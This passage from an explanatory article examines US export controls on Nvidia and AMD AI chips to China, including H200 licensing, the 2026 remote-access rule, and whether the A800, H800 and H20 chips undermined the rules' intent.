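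Few of the permitted chips had reached China by the summer. In July a Commerce Department official described the quantity to Congress as "very small", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

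Records that a House committee released in November show licences approved between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. The entries read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they are not evidence of sales.

The latest change restricts chips according to who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim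 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's summary mentions no change to the performance limits.

### Lawful products or a defeated rule?

Nvidia had a good case that the A800 and H800 were lawful products of the kind the rule encouraged. The government required a licence only for chips that reached both of two published thresholds. It presumably expected companies to sell chips that didn't, since the Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". An analyst quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* called the A800 a repackaged A100 and thought the change made "ample business sense". Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

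But the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2022 that it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and develop AI with them. Allowing the sale of a chip with all of the A100's processing power did little to achieve that. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had to write special software to cope with the chips' slower links, so the limit had some effect, but it did not keep the company from training a leading model.

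These two views are compatible because Nvidia obeyed a rule that tested the wrong thing. The bureau could correct the test for future exports, but more than thirteen months passed before the revision took effect, and Chinese buyers kept the chips they had bought in the meantime.

It is harder to argue that the H20 defeated the rule's purpose. The 2023 revision was mainly aimed at training, and by that standard it worked, because the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed. The H20 looks like a failure of the rule only if the government also wanted to limit how well China could run models. The government restricted the chip in April 2025 and reversed course three months later, which suggests that it had not decided whether it wanted that limit.
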